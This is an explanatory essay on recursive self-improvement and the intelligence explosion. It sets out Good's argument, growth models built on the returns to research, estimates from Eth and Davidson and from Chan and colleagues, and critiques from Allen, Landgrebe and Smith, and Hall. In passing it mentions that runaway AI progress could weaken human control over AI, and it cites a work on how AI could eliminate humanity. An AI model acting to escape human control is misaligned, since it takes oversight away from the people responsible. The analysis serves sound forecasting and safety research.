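# Can AI development bootstrap itself? Understanding, social context and the premise of exponential growth

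## What it means for AI development to bootstrap itself

AI development bootstraps itself if AI systems produce better AI systems, which produce still better ones, with less and less human help. This loop is usually called recursive self-improvement. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) uses the term broadly, to cover systems that edit their own files, systems that build new systems, loops in which people still do almost all the work, and loops whose gains soon run out. An intelligence explosion is the much stronger case in which recursive self-improvement makes capability grow at an accelerating rate, far beyond the human level.

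The loop can involve more than a single program rewriting its own code. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a research system that combines AI agents, people, automated tests and computing hardware, where each cycle's improvements add to the capacity for the next. Greater use of AI in a laboratory does not by itself show that such a cycle is running, and anyone who reports one has to state where and how much people still take part.

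### Good's argument and its four claims

In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good argued that AI development could bootstrap itself, and *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) starts from his key passage. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good wrote that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", and that the first ultraintelligent machine, which he expected by 2000, would be the last invention that people ever needed to make.

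The argument is short because the definition does half the work. A machine that beats everyone at all intellectual activity beats them at AI research by stipulation, and needs no human help with the thinking. The definition does not cover what happens over the following rounds, and "unquestionably" has to stretch across that gap. Taken apart, the argument makes four claims:

1. AI can do AI research.
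2. It can do so without people.
3. Each gain in capability yields at least a proportionate further gain.
4. This continues through many rounds.

Each of these can be true while the next is false. For example, AI can do research without being able to do it alone. According to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026), that was roughly the state of the industry in August 2026, when people still selected the research goals, validated the results and oversaw the computing infrastructure.

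Machines could also do all of the research and get less out of every round. Chalmers's proportionality thesis rules this out. It holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He considers it the most crucial assumption in the argument and the most promising one to resist. Suppose that a 10% increase in intelligence yields only a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Even if the rounds never stop, the total gain never exceeds about 21%. The thesis would also fail if more intelligent systems were not better designers.

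Finally, gains can stay proportionate for a while and then diminish. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) call this a growth spurt and describe two causes. One is that AI may speed up only part of the work. If training a model takes two steps of equal cost and AI improves only one of them, the total cost can never fall below half its original level. The other is that whatever AI is improving may have little room for improvement. Low-level code that already runs at 50% efficiency, for example, can become at most twice as efficient.

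Chalmers accepts that the laws of physics rule out an endless series of rounds, but his argument requires only enough rounds to reach superintelligence, which he defines as a system as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He suggests that the proportionality thesis might only have to hold for something like a hundred steps. He also thinks it unlikely that human brains are anywhere near the physical limit.

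### Assistance, automation and acceleration

Different evidence is needed to show that AI helps researchers, that it replaces them, and that AI progress is feeding on itself. People often mistake the first for the second and treat either as proof of the third.

Assistance is the weakest of these conditions. Researchers now use AI to speed up their own work, but observers disagree about what that amounts to. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that some see the early stages of Good's loop, while others see one more tool, comparable to the modern programming languages that replaced machine code or the spreadsheets that replaced paper. Feedback of this kind is common in technology, which supports the second view. Better chips, for example, run the software that engineers use to design still better chips. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence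 explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, accepts this point but argues that AI may differ in how much of the work it could take over, because as machines replace people on more tasks, each software advance speeds up a larger share of the whole process.

Research is automated when it no longer requires human researchers. Cunningham and colleagues count it as automatable when AI can autonomously make improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers, at equal cost. Companies might still keep their researchers because of regulation or because new methods spread slowly.

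Full automation is not enough to make progress accelerate, although some writers have treated it as if it were. A laboratory that replaced a thousand researchers with a thousand equally able machines would at first advance as fast as before. If good ideas became harder to find, it would then slow down, just as a human laboratory would. It would speed up only if its discoveries enlarged or improved the machine workforce fast enough to more than make up for that difficulty, and if no other input ran short, such as data or compute (the processing power that developers use to train, run and experiment on AI systems).

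Acceleration can be mild or strong. In the mild form, AI makes research faster by a fixed multiple. Ord's example is a tenfold speed-up, which would fit a decade of human-only progress into each year without changing the shape of the curve. He thinks even that could be dangerous. Cunningham and colleagues call the strong form self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI systems are enough to speed up progress while human labour, training compute and all other outside inputs stay fixed. AI companies have been adding staff and chips rapidly, and progress that speeds up for that reason is weak evidence about whether AI can sustain the acceleration. In September 2026, Cunningham's group and Chan and colleagues both judged that the gains from AI in research had not yet reached the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration.

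Current papers define "intelligence explosion" in incompatible ways. Chan and colleagues define it as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. Cunningham and colleagues define it as capability going to infinity in finite time. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes each generation of AI building the next faster and better than the last, "resulting in exponential growth in AI capabilities". A forecaster could therefore expect an explosion under one definition and rule it out under another without contradiction.

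### The shapes of growth

The differences are easiest to see in one equation, where A stands for capability and t for time:

dA/dt = kA^p

The left side is the pace of progress. The constant k sets how fast things go overall, and the growth exponent p sets how strongly the pace depends on the level already reached: doubling A multiplies the pace by 2^p. (Ord writes r for the exponent, a letter that Chan and colleagues use for a different quantity, the returns to research effort.)

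With p = 0, growth is linear, and capability rises by the same amount every year. With p = 1, the pace rises in proportion to capability, and growth follows the exponential A(t) = A₀e^(kt), where A₀ is the starting level. Capability then grows by a constant percentage per year, and its doubling time stays the same. Above p = 1, growth is hyperbolic, and the doubling time keeps shrinking. In all these cases, each doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before. The table applies this rule to a technology whose first doubling takes two years, and counts ten doublings as a thousandfold rise.

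| p | Growth | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | Time to a thousandfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Linear | 2 | about 2,050 years |
| 0.5 | Quadratic | 1.41 | about 150 years |
| 0.9 | Slightly slower than exponential | 1.07 | about 28 years |
| 1 | Exponential | 1 | 20 years |
| 1.1 | Hyperbolic | 0.93 | about 15 years |
| 2 | Hyperbolic | 0.5 | just under 4 years |

Claim 3, that each gain yields at least a proportionate further gain, means that p is at least 1. If p is exactly 1, growth is exponential, which may be quite slow. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, points out that a thousandfold rise takes almost 350 years at 2% a year, and 20 years even with a doubling every two years. For this reason, most authors who model an intelligence explosion have turned to faster-than-exponential growth.

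They usually choose the hyperbola. When p = 2, the doublings last two years, one year, six months, three months and so on, and any finite number of them adds up to less than four years. The curve therefore passes every finite level before a fixed date, reaching the thousandfold mark about a day and a half before it and the millionfold mark about two minutes before. When p = 1.1, the doublings shorten much more slowly, but their sum is still finite, about thirty years.

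The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff published a model of this kind in 1985. In his model, computers double in speed every two years while humans do the research. Once the researchers are programs running on those computers, each doubling halves the time to the next. Chalmers calls this a speed explosion and treats it as logically independent of an intelligence explosion, since a machine can become faster without becoming more intelligent, or more intelligent without becoming faster. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 model is also hyperbolic. By Thorstad's figures, the first doubling of intelligence takes 7.5 months, the thousandfold mark comes after 17.9, and the curve becomes infinite after 18.

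Defenders of hyperbolic models expect them to fail at some point before the fixed date when the curve becomes infinite. They claim only that the curve fits a substantial part of the path, and fits it better than an equally simple alternative such as an exponential. That part might last only a short time and still cover an enormous range of capability, because most of a hyperbola's rise comes near the end. That nothing real becomes infinite is therefore a poor objection, and Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes anything will.

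What comes after the good fit is usually an S-shaped curve. The standard version subtracts a braking term from exponential growth:

dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

Here K is a ceiling. When A is 1% of K, the growth rate is 99% of what it would be with no ceiling, a difference too small to notice in the data. At half of K the rate has halved, and from there the curve flattens towards K. Hyperbolic growth can also flatten in this way. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues published a hyperbolic model of world population that reached infinity in 2026, but the United Nations projections that Thorstad cites had population levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100. Even a long record of rapid growth is therefore weak evidence for claim 4, which needs a separate argument that the ceiling is far away.

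A further difficulty is that p depends on the measure used. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points. But Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure, the odds of beating a fixed opponent, and those odds have grown exponentially. Chalmers concedes that for any measure of intelligence on which his argument works, there is almost certainly a rescaled one on which it fails, and he asks for a measure that matches our intuitive sense of how intelligent a system is. Some of the dispute does not depend on the scale. Ord notes that if a quantity goes to infinity by a fixed date, so does its logarithm. For slower growth, a claim that returns are "proportionate" means little without a stated measure.

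### Which claim each objection attacks

Critics who hold that making a mind requires understanding it dispute claim 2, that AI can do the research without people. They can accept that machines write code and run experiments, but they deny that a machine could supply the understanding needed to make a better mind. They call the belief that a machine could improve itself without limit the bootstrap fallacy. Good (1965) accepted part of their premise in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, where he held that people would need to understand more about the human brain, or human thought, to design the first ultraintelligent machine. He thought such machines would design all the later ones, on principles that he did not try to guess.

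Critics who hold that intelligence depends on society also dispute claim 2. In their view, the machine lacks something it needs because it does not belong to a community, so people have to stay involved however capable it becomes at separate tasks.

The growth critique disputes claims 3 and 4 but not claim 2. Thorstad is willing to grant, for the sake of argument, that artificial agents may approach human intelligence. He disputes that gains would keep pace with the rising difficulty of finding new ideas, and that they would do so while intelligence grew by several orders of magnitude. A laboratory that ran for years without people would seriously weaken the critiques based on understanding or society, but it would not affect Thorstad's objection.

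## The case that AI research can become self-accelerating

Supporters of the intelligence explosion hypothesis accept that ideas get harder to find as a field advances, but claim that AI could enlarge the research effort faster than the difficulty rises. Since 2013 their arguments have moved from analogies with evolution to equations, and then to estimates of the equations' parameters.

### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

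Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, thought earlier models had missed the point of Good's argument. Several writers had formulas for sharp speed-ups in economic or technological growth, but very few had formally modelled a machine that designs a more intelligent machine. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he identified the key issue as the returns on cognitive reinvestment. Someone invests computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, and gets mental work in return. Some of that work can go into building larger, faster or better-designed minds, which then do more work. Claim 3, in these terms, is that the returns do not shrink from one round to the next.

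Yudkowsky takes the continued growth of hominid brains as evidence that the marginal fitness returns on brain size were increasing, presumably because improvements in the brain's wiring made each addition more useful. Brains use a great deal of energy, so natural selection enlarges them only while the advantage of extra tissue outweighs the burden of fueling it. He rejects the simpler reading that the fossils directly show how intelligence rises with brain size. If he is right, better algorithms raised the value of more hardware, and AI developers could hope for the same effect.

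The inference has two weak points. First, fitness differs from intelligence. A hominid only slightly cleverer than its rivals might have left many more descendants, even if each further gain in intelligence was small. Second, natural selection produced the improvements, so the fossil record can show that they were available without showing that a mind could have found them for itself.

Yudkowsky also examines recent history, including Moore's Law (the long-running doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) and the progress of chess programs. In both cases the designers' brains stayed much the same while their products improved enormously. A supporter can argue that designers who improved along with their products would have done even better. A sceptic can reply that the chip industry kept up its pace only by employing far more researchers. Yudkowsky discusses such disputes at length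 and proposes settling them by having each side write down its return-on-investment curve and checking which curves the historical record already rules out.

### The economists' equation

Economists already had a curve of this kind. Charles Jones introduced it in 1995 to explain the growth of whole economies, and in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* Ord shows how later writers adapted it to AI. It relates the pace of progress to the number of researchers and to the progress they have already made:

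dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of the technology, L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for each researcher's productivity. The argument depends mostly on the other two symbols.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures duplicated effort. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. At λ = 0.8 they make only 1.74 times as much, because some of them repeat each other's work or get in each other's way.

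The exponent β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If the technology doubles while the staff stays the same size, the percentage growth rate falls to 71% of what it was when β = 0.5, and to half when β = 1.

With a fixed staff, therefore, any β above zero makes progress slower than exponential. Human researchers can still sustain exponential growth if their numbers grow exponentially. The growth rate of A stays constant only if L^λ rises as fast as A^β, which happens when A grows λ/β times as fast as the research effort. λ/β is the returns ratio r, the number of times the technology doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort.

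Automation changes where the labour comes from. If AI does all the research, the amount of labour depends on the compute available, C, and on how much research each unit of compute yields. Let A stand for that efficiency. Then:

L = C·A

If a developer makes the software twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers. Putting this into the first equation gives:

dA/dt = δ (C·A)^λ A^(1−β) = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

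With a fixed stock of compute, δC^λ is just a constant. The equation then has the familiar form dA/dt = kA^p, with

p = 1 + λ − β

Growth is therefore hyperbolic if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if r is above 1. This applies once software does the research, because every improvement then adds to the workforce looking for the next one. An r above 1 does not make human research accelerate in this way, because better software does not produce more human researchers.

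Suppose efficiency first doubles 12 months after full automation. Each later doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

| | λ = 0.8, β = 0.5 | λ = 0.8, β = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| r | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| p | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Length of each doubling, relative to the last | 0.81 | 1.15 |
| Second doubling | 9.7 months | 13.8 months |
| Fifth doubling | 5.2 months | 20.9 months |
| Tenth doubling | 1.8 months | 41.8 months |
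| First ten doublings together | 56 months | 242 months |
| All doublings together | 64 months | no finite total |

With β at 0.5, efficiency rises a thousandfold in less than five years, and under the equation, all further doublings occur within the next eight months. With β at 1.0, the same rise takes about twenty years, and progress keeps slowing.

Automation makes a large difference even in the slower case. With a human staff of fixed size and the same β of 1.0, each doubling would take twice as long as the last, and ten doublings would take about a thousand years.

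*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) derives a similar threshold from a different model, which compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress becomes harder. In this model, the threshold does not have to fall at a particular level of AI capability, and it can depend on whether companies share their improvements. If they do, the field as a whole can become self-amplifying even though no single company would be on its own.

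### Estimates of r for AI software

The equation doesn't determine which case applies to AI. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) is the best-known attempt to find out. Eth and Davidson ask what would happen if AI took over all AI research while the amount of hardware stayed fixed, so that only better software could drive progress.

Eth and Davidson argue that a company that has finished training an advanced model can use the same chips to run a great many copies of it, because training takes far more compute than running one copy. They estimate that the number of copies would probably be hundreds of thousands in 2025 and many millions within a few years. They guess that this sudden supply of AI researchers might cut the doubling time of software efficiency from about six months to one or two.

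That first jump would happen whatever the value of r. The second step concerns what follows, which they illustrate with a toy model. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same hardware runs two researchers. If the next doubling takes four papers, twice as many as the first, it also takes two months and the pace stays the same. Six papers would take the pair three months, so progress would slow, while three papers would take a month and a half, so progress would speed up. If the number of papers required keeps rising by half with each doubling, the number of researchers becomes infinite after eight months.

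Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software in a field improved with how fast research effort in that field grew. If efficiency doubled twice while cumulative effort doubled once, r is 2. No AI system has yet done all the research in a field, so the data cover work by human researchers, and the method assumes that AI labour would have the same returns. Most of the estimates come from the research group Epoch AI.

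| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer vision (training efficiency) | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (data needed to learn by trial and error) | 1.6 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Boolean satisfiability (checking whether a logical formula can be true) | 3.5 |
| Linear programming (a kind of mathematical optimisation) | 1.1 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

Eth and Davidson consider computer vision the most relevant of the fields that Epoch analysed. Epoch measured effort there by the number of researchers, and its range for r is 0.8 to 2.4. The estimate in the last row is much rougher. The median algorithm improved by 28% a year on large problems, while American programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7% a year, and dividing the first rate by the second gives 4. Eth and Davidson advise readers to be especially cautious about that figure.

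Eth and Davidson then adjust for what the data leave out. Techniques that developers apply after the main training run, such as fine-tuning a model or connecting it to tools, multiply the gains from better training. Eth and Davidson think these and similar gains might raise r by up to a factor of two. New capabilities, which measures of efficiency mostly miss, might double it again. Their best guess is then roughly 1 to 4. But researchers made the historical gains while their supply of compute was growing, and the added compute may have caused some of those gains. To account for fixed hardware, Eth and Davidson lower the range to about 0.5 to 2.

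This final range depends heavily on judgement, since both the upward and the downward corrections are informed guesses. It extends well above and below the threshold. Without duplicated effort, each doubling takes twice as long as the last if r is 0.5, but only 71% as long if r is 2. Eth and Davidson conclude that a software intelligence explosion on fixed hardware is "at least decently likely" if people do not prevent it, but that nobody can be confident either way.

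Eth and Davidson also question the estimates. Most of the AI data concern the compute needed to train a system, whereas the toy model depends on the compute needed to run one. Headcounts do not measure the quality of the researchers. A growing supply of chips may have let researchers make the easy discoveries at each new scale, which they could no longer do if the supply stopped growing. Eth and Davidson accept that the relationship between cumulative effort and progress may be an artefact, although they find the relationship more plausible than the main alternatives. They expect r to fall to zero as software approaches its physical limits, but see no reason to think the first fully automated research systems would already be close to those limits.

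Progress could still be dramatic for a time even if it slows down. With an r of 0.7 and a first doubling of one month, their figures give roughly a thirtyfold improvement in just under a year. They consider this similar to the current annual gain from software, hardware and spending combined, and it would come when AI could already do all AI research.

Other feedback loops might reinforce the software loop. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model several research sectors at once in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* Better software can make hardware research more productive, for example, and better hardware can do the same for software research. Higher economic output also funds more research. Growth becomes faster than exponential if these loops together overcome diminishing returns, even if the software loop could not do so alone.

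In their simple simulation, calibrated to trends in AI progress, the model reaches infinity within six years if AI takes over all software research and 5% of the research in other sectors. The result does not show how soon AI will reach that level of automation. Tasks that resist automation do not change the outcome if automation of the other tasks advances fast enough. Chan and colleagues cite this as indirect evidence that such tasks need not prevent an explosion, but note that nobody has data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much they would hold back the rest.

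*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Forethought, August 2025) estimates about a 60% chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year.

### More researchers or better ones

In the equation with L = C·A, doubling A lets the same chips do twice as much research work by running twice as many automated researchers, each no more intelligent than before. Ord therefore says that the equation describes an efficiency explosion, or more precisely a labour explosion. Good and Yudkowsky, by contrast, were arguing about gains in intelligence.

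Economists have a good reason to substitute efficiency for intelligence, because they can measure efficiency, at least roughly, without settling on a scale for intelligence. Ord also thinks the model may give a lower bound. An AI workforce could spend part of its time making AI more intelligent, and presumably would whenever that was the better use of its effort.

The substitution can also make an explosion look easier than it is. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that in the standard model, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led OpenAI's first work on GPT models, which the paper calls implausible. If a problem needs one exceptional researcher, a million extra copies of an average one may not solve it, and L overstates the useful labour.

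*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* separates two channels of feedback. Capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI can perform, and efficiency is the amount of research it produces per unit of compute on those tasks. A gain in efficiency is like adding more automated researchers, while a gain in capability lets them do tasks that they could not do before, however many of them there were. Researchers could estimate the strength of each channel by dividing an observable growth rate by the growth rate of research inputs, much as Eth and Davidson do for software as a whole.

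Chan and colleagues draw a more favourable conclusion from the same point about genius. If many mediocre researchers cannot replace one brilliant one, then a system that becomes brilliant adds more to the research effort than the standard equation implies. The argument therefore supports the case for an explosion only if AI systems can find large gains in capability, and counts against it if they mostly find ways to run more efficiently.

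### The September 2026 paper

Chan and colleagues published their paper on 28 September 2026. Besides Hinton and Bengio, its 22 authors include Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Eric Horvitz, the chief scientific officer of Microsoft. Pachocki, Clark and Horvitz signed in a personal capacity, according to the Greek news site InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026). Eth and Davidson are also among the authors, as is the economist Anton Korinek, who worked with Davidson on the model with several sectors. The paper therefore adds prominent support to the earlier work but is not an independent check on it.

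Chan and colleagues claim that AI is on track to automate most AI research and development within a few years, and possibly all of it. They say the existing evidence, which they call preliminary, is consistent with an explosion in AI capabilities through better software alone. They want governments to prepare now because an explosion could happen faster than society can adapt, weaken human control over AI and give one company or state a decisive lead.

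Chan and colleagues estimate the size of the automated workforce from the compute available to run it. OpenAI alone has enough compute to generate about ten trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models generated an average of about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. If that represents a day's work, the compute could support about 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million, compared with the few thousand people who now do such research at the leading companies. The estimate assumes that AI systems as good as expert researchers would need about as much compute to run as today's systems do.

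They take their estimates of the returns to research, r, from a 2025 publication by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill. The central estimates for three subfields of AI lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but the 90% ranges are wide, at about 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2. Only the last range lies entirely above 1.

Chan and colleagues average the central estimates and get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. With these values, each doubling of software efficiency takes 76% as long as the one before. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, their figure for recent gains in training efficiency, they find that progress becomes ten times faster after about 17 months, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. The calculation holds only if r stays at this level and nothing else becomes a bottleneck.

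The λ of 1.40 in this calculation is oddly high. In Jones's model, as Ord presents it, λ cannot exceed 1, because extra researchers duplicate work. A λ of 1.40 means that twice as many researchers make 2.6 times as much progress. If λ is cut to 1 and β stays at 1.01, the acceleration disappears.

But that test is too harsh, because the estimates of λ and β came from the same data, and steady growth in a field determines their ratio, r, much more precisely than either value alone. A fairer test keeps r at about 1.4 and sets λ to 1, which lowers β to about 0.72. Progress still accelerates, but more slowly than in the published estimate. Each doubling takes 82% as long as the last, and the tenfold speed-up arrives after about 23 months.

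The paper's supplement lists further reasons why estimates of r may be too high or too low. Some software improvements, such as the transformer, the network design behind current language models, bring much larger gains when developers train with a lot of compute. Estimates from a period of rapidly growing compute may therefore be too high for a period in which compute stays fixed. Most estimates also leave out improvements that developers make after the main training run, which would make the estimates too low. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the people who had published in a field, and that count can be too high or too low depending on where the field's boundaries lie.

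The form of the equation is uncertain too. Economists have tested it on technologies that improved by a few percent a year, but an intelligence explosion would involve much faster growth. Chan and colleagues note that some problems have to be solved in sequence, so unlimited labour could not bring unlimited progress, even if the equation implies otherwise.

Data could also run short, because the supply of internet text is on course to grow too slowly to sustain even the present rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and programming, developers have got around this by having models generate their own attempts and learn from the ones that work. The same method may suit AI research, where an AI system can quickly test whether a change helps, but it may not suit biology, where experiments are slower and more expensive. Chan and colleagues also consider the evidence on compute for experiments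 mixed, and they have no direct evidence on how much long training runs would slow the loop.

AI companies hold much of the missing information. To estimate r properly, researchers would need to know how each company divides its research budget among staff, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers. Chan and colleagues propose that governments consider requiring companies to report these figures, along with the share of research that AI performs and how fast their algorithms are improving.

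## The objection that improving a mind requires understanding it

All the estimates of r are based on the assumption that machines could take over AI research. One group of critics denies this. They argue that a designer must understand what it designs, and that no system understands its own intelligence well enough to design something that surpasses it. If both claims are true, the loop never starts, or it stops after a few rounds because the machines have become too complicated for their designers, human or artificial, to improve.

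The critics disagree about how lasting the obstacle is. Some say that nobody understands minds well enough yet, while others argue on mathematical grounds that nobody ever could. A third group points to fifty years of learning programs that stalled.

### The complexity brake

In 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves argued in *MIT Technology Review* that the singularity, the point at which machine intelligence far exceeds ours, was not near. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expected it around 2045, based on long exponential trends in computing. Allen and Greaves replied that faster hardware would not be enough, because it only runs today's software faster. More intelligent software, they wrote, "requires a prior scientific understanding of the foundations of human cognition", which scientists had barely begun to acquire. *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) reprints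 long passages from both sides.

Allen and Greaves also expected that understanding to come ever more slowly, because of what they called the complexity brake. As scientists go deeper into a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge to describe it, and their theories grow more complicated. A computer has billions of identical transistors, but they said evolution and the environment have refined every circuit in the brain individually, so each discovery leaves more to explain. *The Complexity Brake*, a blog post that quotes the passage, extends the idea to cancer and macroeconomics.

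In the economists' equation, the complexity brake amounts to a high β, but a workforce that grows fast enough can still overcome it. Allen and Greaves acknowledged that a singularity might happen one day.

Kurzweil replied that the brain cannot be as varied as they claimed. If every circuit were unique, the design would take up hundreds of trillions of bytes, but the genome, which has to contain the design, holds only tens of millions. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, so each byte would have to account for at least a million of them. The brain must therefore repeat the same patterns many times. Experience adds much information after birth, but AI systems can learn from experience too.

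This limits the length of the recipe, not how hard the result is to understand. A few lines of code can produce behaviour that nobody can predict without running them. Kurzweil made a better point almost in passing, that much of AI had progressed "without significant insight as to how the brain performs similar functions". If so, AI could advance quickly even if brain science progressed slowly.

Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, argued that people can scan and simulate systems that they do not understand. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* outlines Allen and Greaves's answer, which is that a scan does not show how the parts behave, and nobody can complete the simulation without knowing that. The outline also lists the option of building something equivalent to a brain from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought this unlikely to succeed by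 2045, because AI research seemed far from its goal and was not speeding up. AI Impacts comments that they gave too little support for anyone to evaluate these claims, and that doing so would require comparable measures of progress in brain science and in AI. AI developers have since made much more progress by building from scratch than anyone has by copying brains.

### A claim of mathematical impossibility

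For Landgrebe and Smith (2023), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, the obstacle is permanent. Jobst Landgrebe founded an AI company and Barry Smith is a philosopher. They accept that the brain obeys the laws of physics, but argue that nobody can use those laws to model it:

1. An artificial general intelligence (AGI) must, by definition, be at least comparable to a human being in intelligence.
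2. Engineers can achieve this only by emulating the human brain and nervous system in software.
3. To emulate a system, they need a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
5. The human brain and nervous system form a complex system.

Landgrebe and Smith conclude that AGI is impossible. They compare it to a perpetual motion machine and say that getting round the problem would take a mathematical discovery more far-reaching than calculus. They rule out even a machine with the general cognitive ability of a crow. They also apply this conclusion to the self-improvement loop. They argue that a machine building a more intelligent successor would at first need help from people, so it would have to communicate with them persuasively in pursuit of very complex goals, which only an AGI could do.

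The conclusion follows from the premises, but premise 2 is doubtful. A chess program can beat a champion whose moves it cannot predict, because it only needs to find good moves of its own. Similarly, even if nobody can ever predict what a particular brain will do next, a machine researcher would only need to find improvements to AI, and it would not have to find them the way a brain does.

The self-improvement loop also doesn't require AGI, because a machine could be good at AI research and very bad at much else. Nor would it need to be especially persuasive to get help in a laboratory whose staff already want a better model.

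### The bootstrap fallacy

A machine might make up for its designers' ignorance by learning, as Alan Turing proposed in 1950. He estimated that about sixty programmers would need fifty years to write an adult mind directly, and suggested programming something like a child's mind and educating it instead. Self-improvement was also a listed topic for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, the founding event of AI research.

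*Self-improving AI* (J. Storrs Hall, 2007) reviews half a century of learning programs that repeatedly improved for a while and then stopped at a disappointingly low level. This record led to the charge of a bootstrap fallacy, which many researchers in AI and cognitive science accepted. Hall agreed that the charge held for the programs people had built, but asked whether it held for every possible program.

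He asked whether there is some level of learning ability at which a program can improve itself without limit. He called that level universality, by analogy with computers. Given enough time and memory, any computer past a modest threshold can compute whatever any other computer can. There might be a similar threshold for learning.

Human-level AI need not be universal in this sense. People might build a machine exactly as intelligent as themselves, which could build another of the same kind, and so on forever without progress. Speed would not guarantee universality either. Hall calculated from Moore's Law that a human-level program would run a thousand times as fast after ten years. It could then read a book in a second and produce a lifetime of human intellectual work in a couple of weeks, but there might still be things it could never learn.

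The case against universality starts with the limits of animal learning. Crows, dolphins and chimpanzees all learn, but every species has a clear ceiling, and chimpanzees will never build even a chimpanzee-level AI. People also learn fastest in childhood and then level off. No known mind has improved itself in a runaway fashion, so anyone who thinks a machine could has to explain how.

Hall used the same comparison to argue against the objection. Chimpanzees and people have almost the same genes, but only people have used inventions to spread across the planet. He took this as a sign that a fairly small change in the brain had crossed a threshold. If so, we can learn little from the limits of chimpanzees about minds past that threshold.

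The failures of past programs are more direct evidence. Some systems learned from experience, but only within an area their programmers had marked out in advance, while others were general but "learned" only when someone programmed them. The most obvious way for a program to extend its abilities is to write more code, and research on automatic programming had largely died out by the time Hall wrote. He expected the first human-level AIs to be secretaries and truck drivers rather than programmers. Language models have since learned to write working code, so the evidence from automatic programming no longer holds.

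The last argument concerns inductive bias, the assumptions built into a learner. Infinitely many rules fit the numbers 2, 4 and 6, so a program that has seen them cannot predict the next number unless it already prefers some rules to others. A strong bias makes learning fast but narrows what the program can learn. It also makes the program more likely to get stuck on a solution that no small change improves, even if a much better one exists. A weak bias leaves the program too many possibilities to search. Any learner fast enough to be useful must therefore be limited in scope.

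That is a good reason to doubt that one learner could excel at everything. But the loop requires only a learner that excels at AI research, and the argument does not rule out a practical bias suited to AI research. A learner's bias can also change with experience.

Hall concluded that universality is possible, chiefly because the scientific community as a whole keeps learning. He also cited Solomonoff's mathematical method of prediction, which can find any regularity in any string of symbols. No computer can carry it out exactly, but programs can approximate it, and Hall saw no barrier to improving the approximations. Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 5* gives this result less weight, because the method is so far from computationally feasible that it hardly helps anyone build a machine.

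The same essay quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who believed in a threshold of this kind. He wrote that below a critical level of complexity, machines that build machines produce ever poorer ones, while above it each can build something more complex than itself. If he was right, fifty years of failure may only mean that every program in that time fell below the threshold. But this defence can explain away any number of failures unless someone specifies in advance where the threshold lies.

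### How AM and Eurisko ran dry

Hall thought that two programs by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat came closest to the kind of learning researchers wanted. AM, which appeared in 1976, explored mathematics. Lenat represented mathematical concepts as short pieces of code in the programming language LISP. He also gave AM many heuristics, rules of thumb for choosing what to try next and judging whether the results were useful and interesting. AM created new concepts by altering the code of old ones, for example by combining two functions or dropping one of a function's inputs, and added the results to its vocabulary.

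Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, recalls that AM seemed to bring super-intelligent machines close, but that no generation of automated super-mathematicians appeared. Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, say the problem was that AM needed new heuristics suited to each new field of mathematics it moved into, and could not discover any powerful ones.

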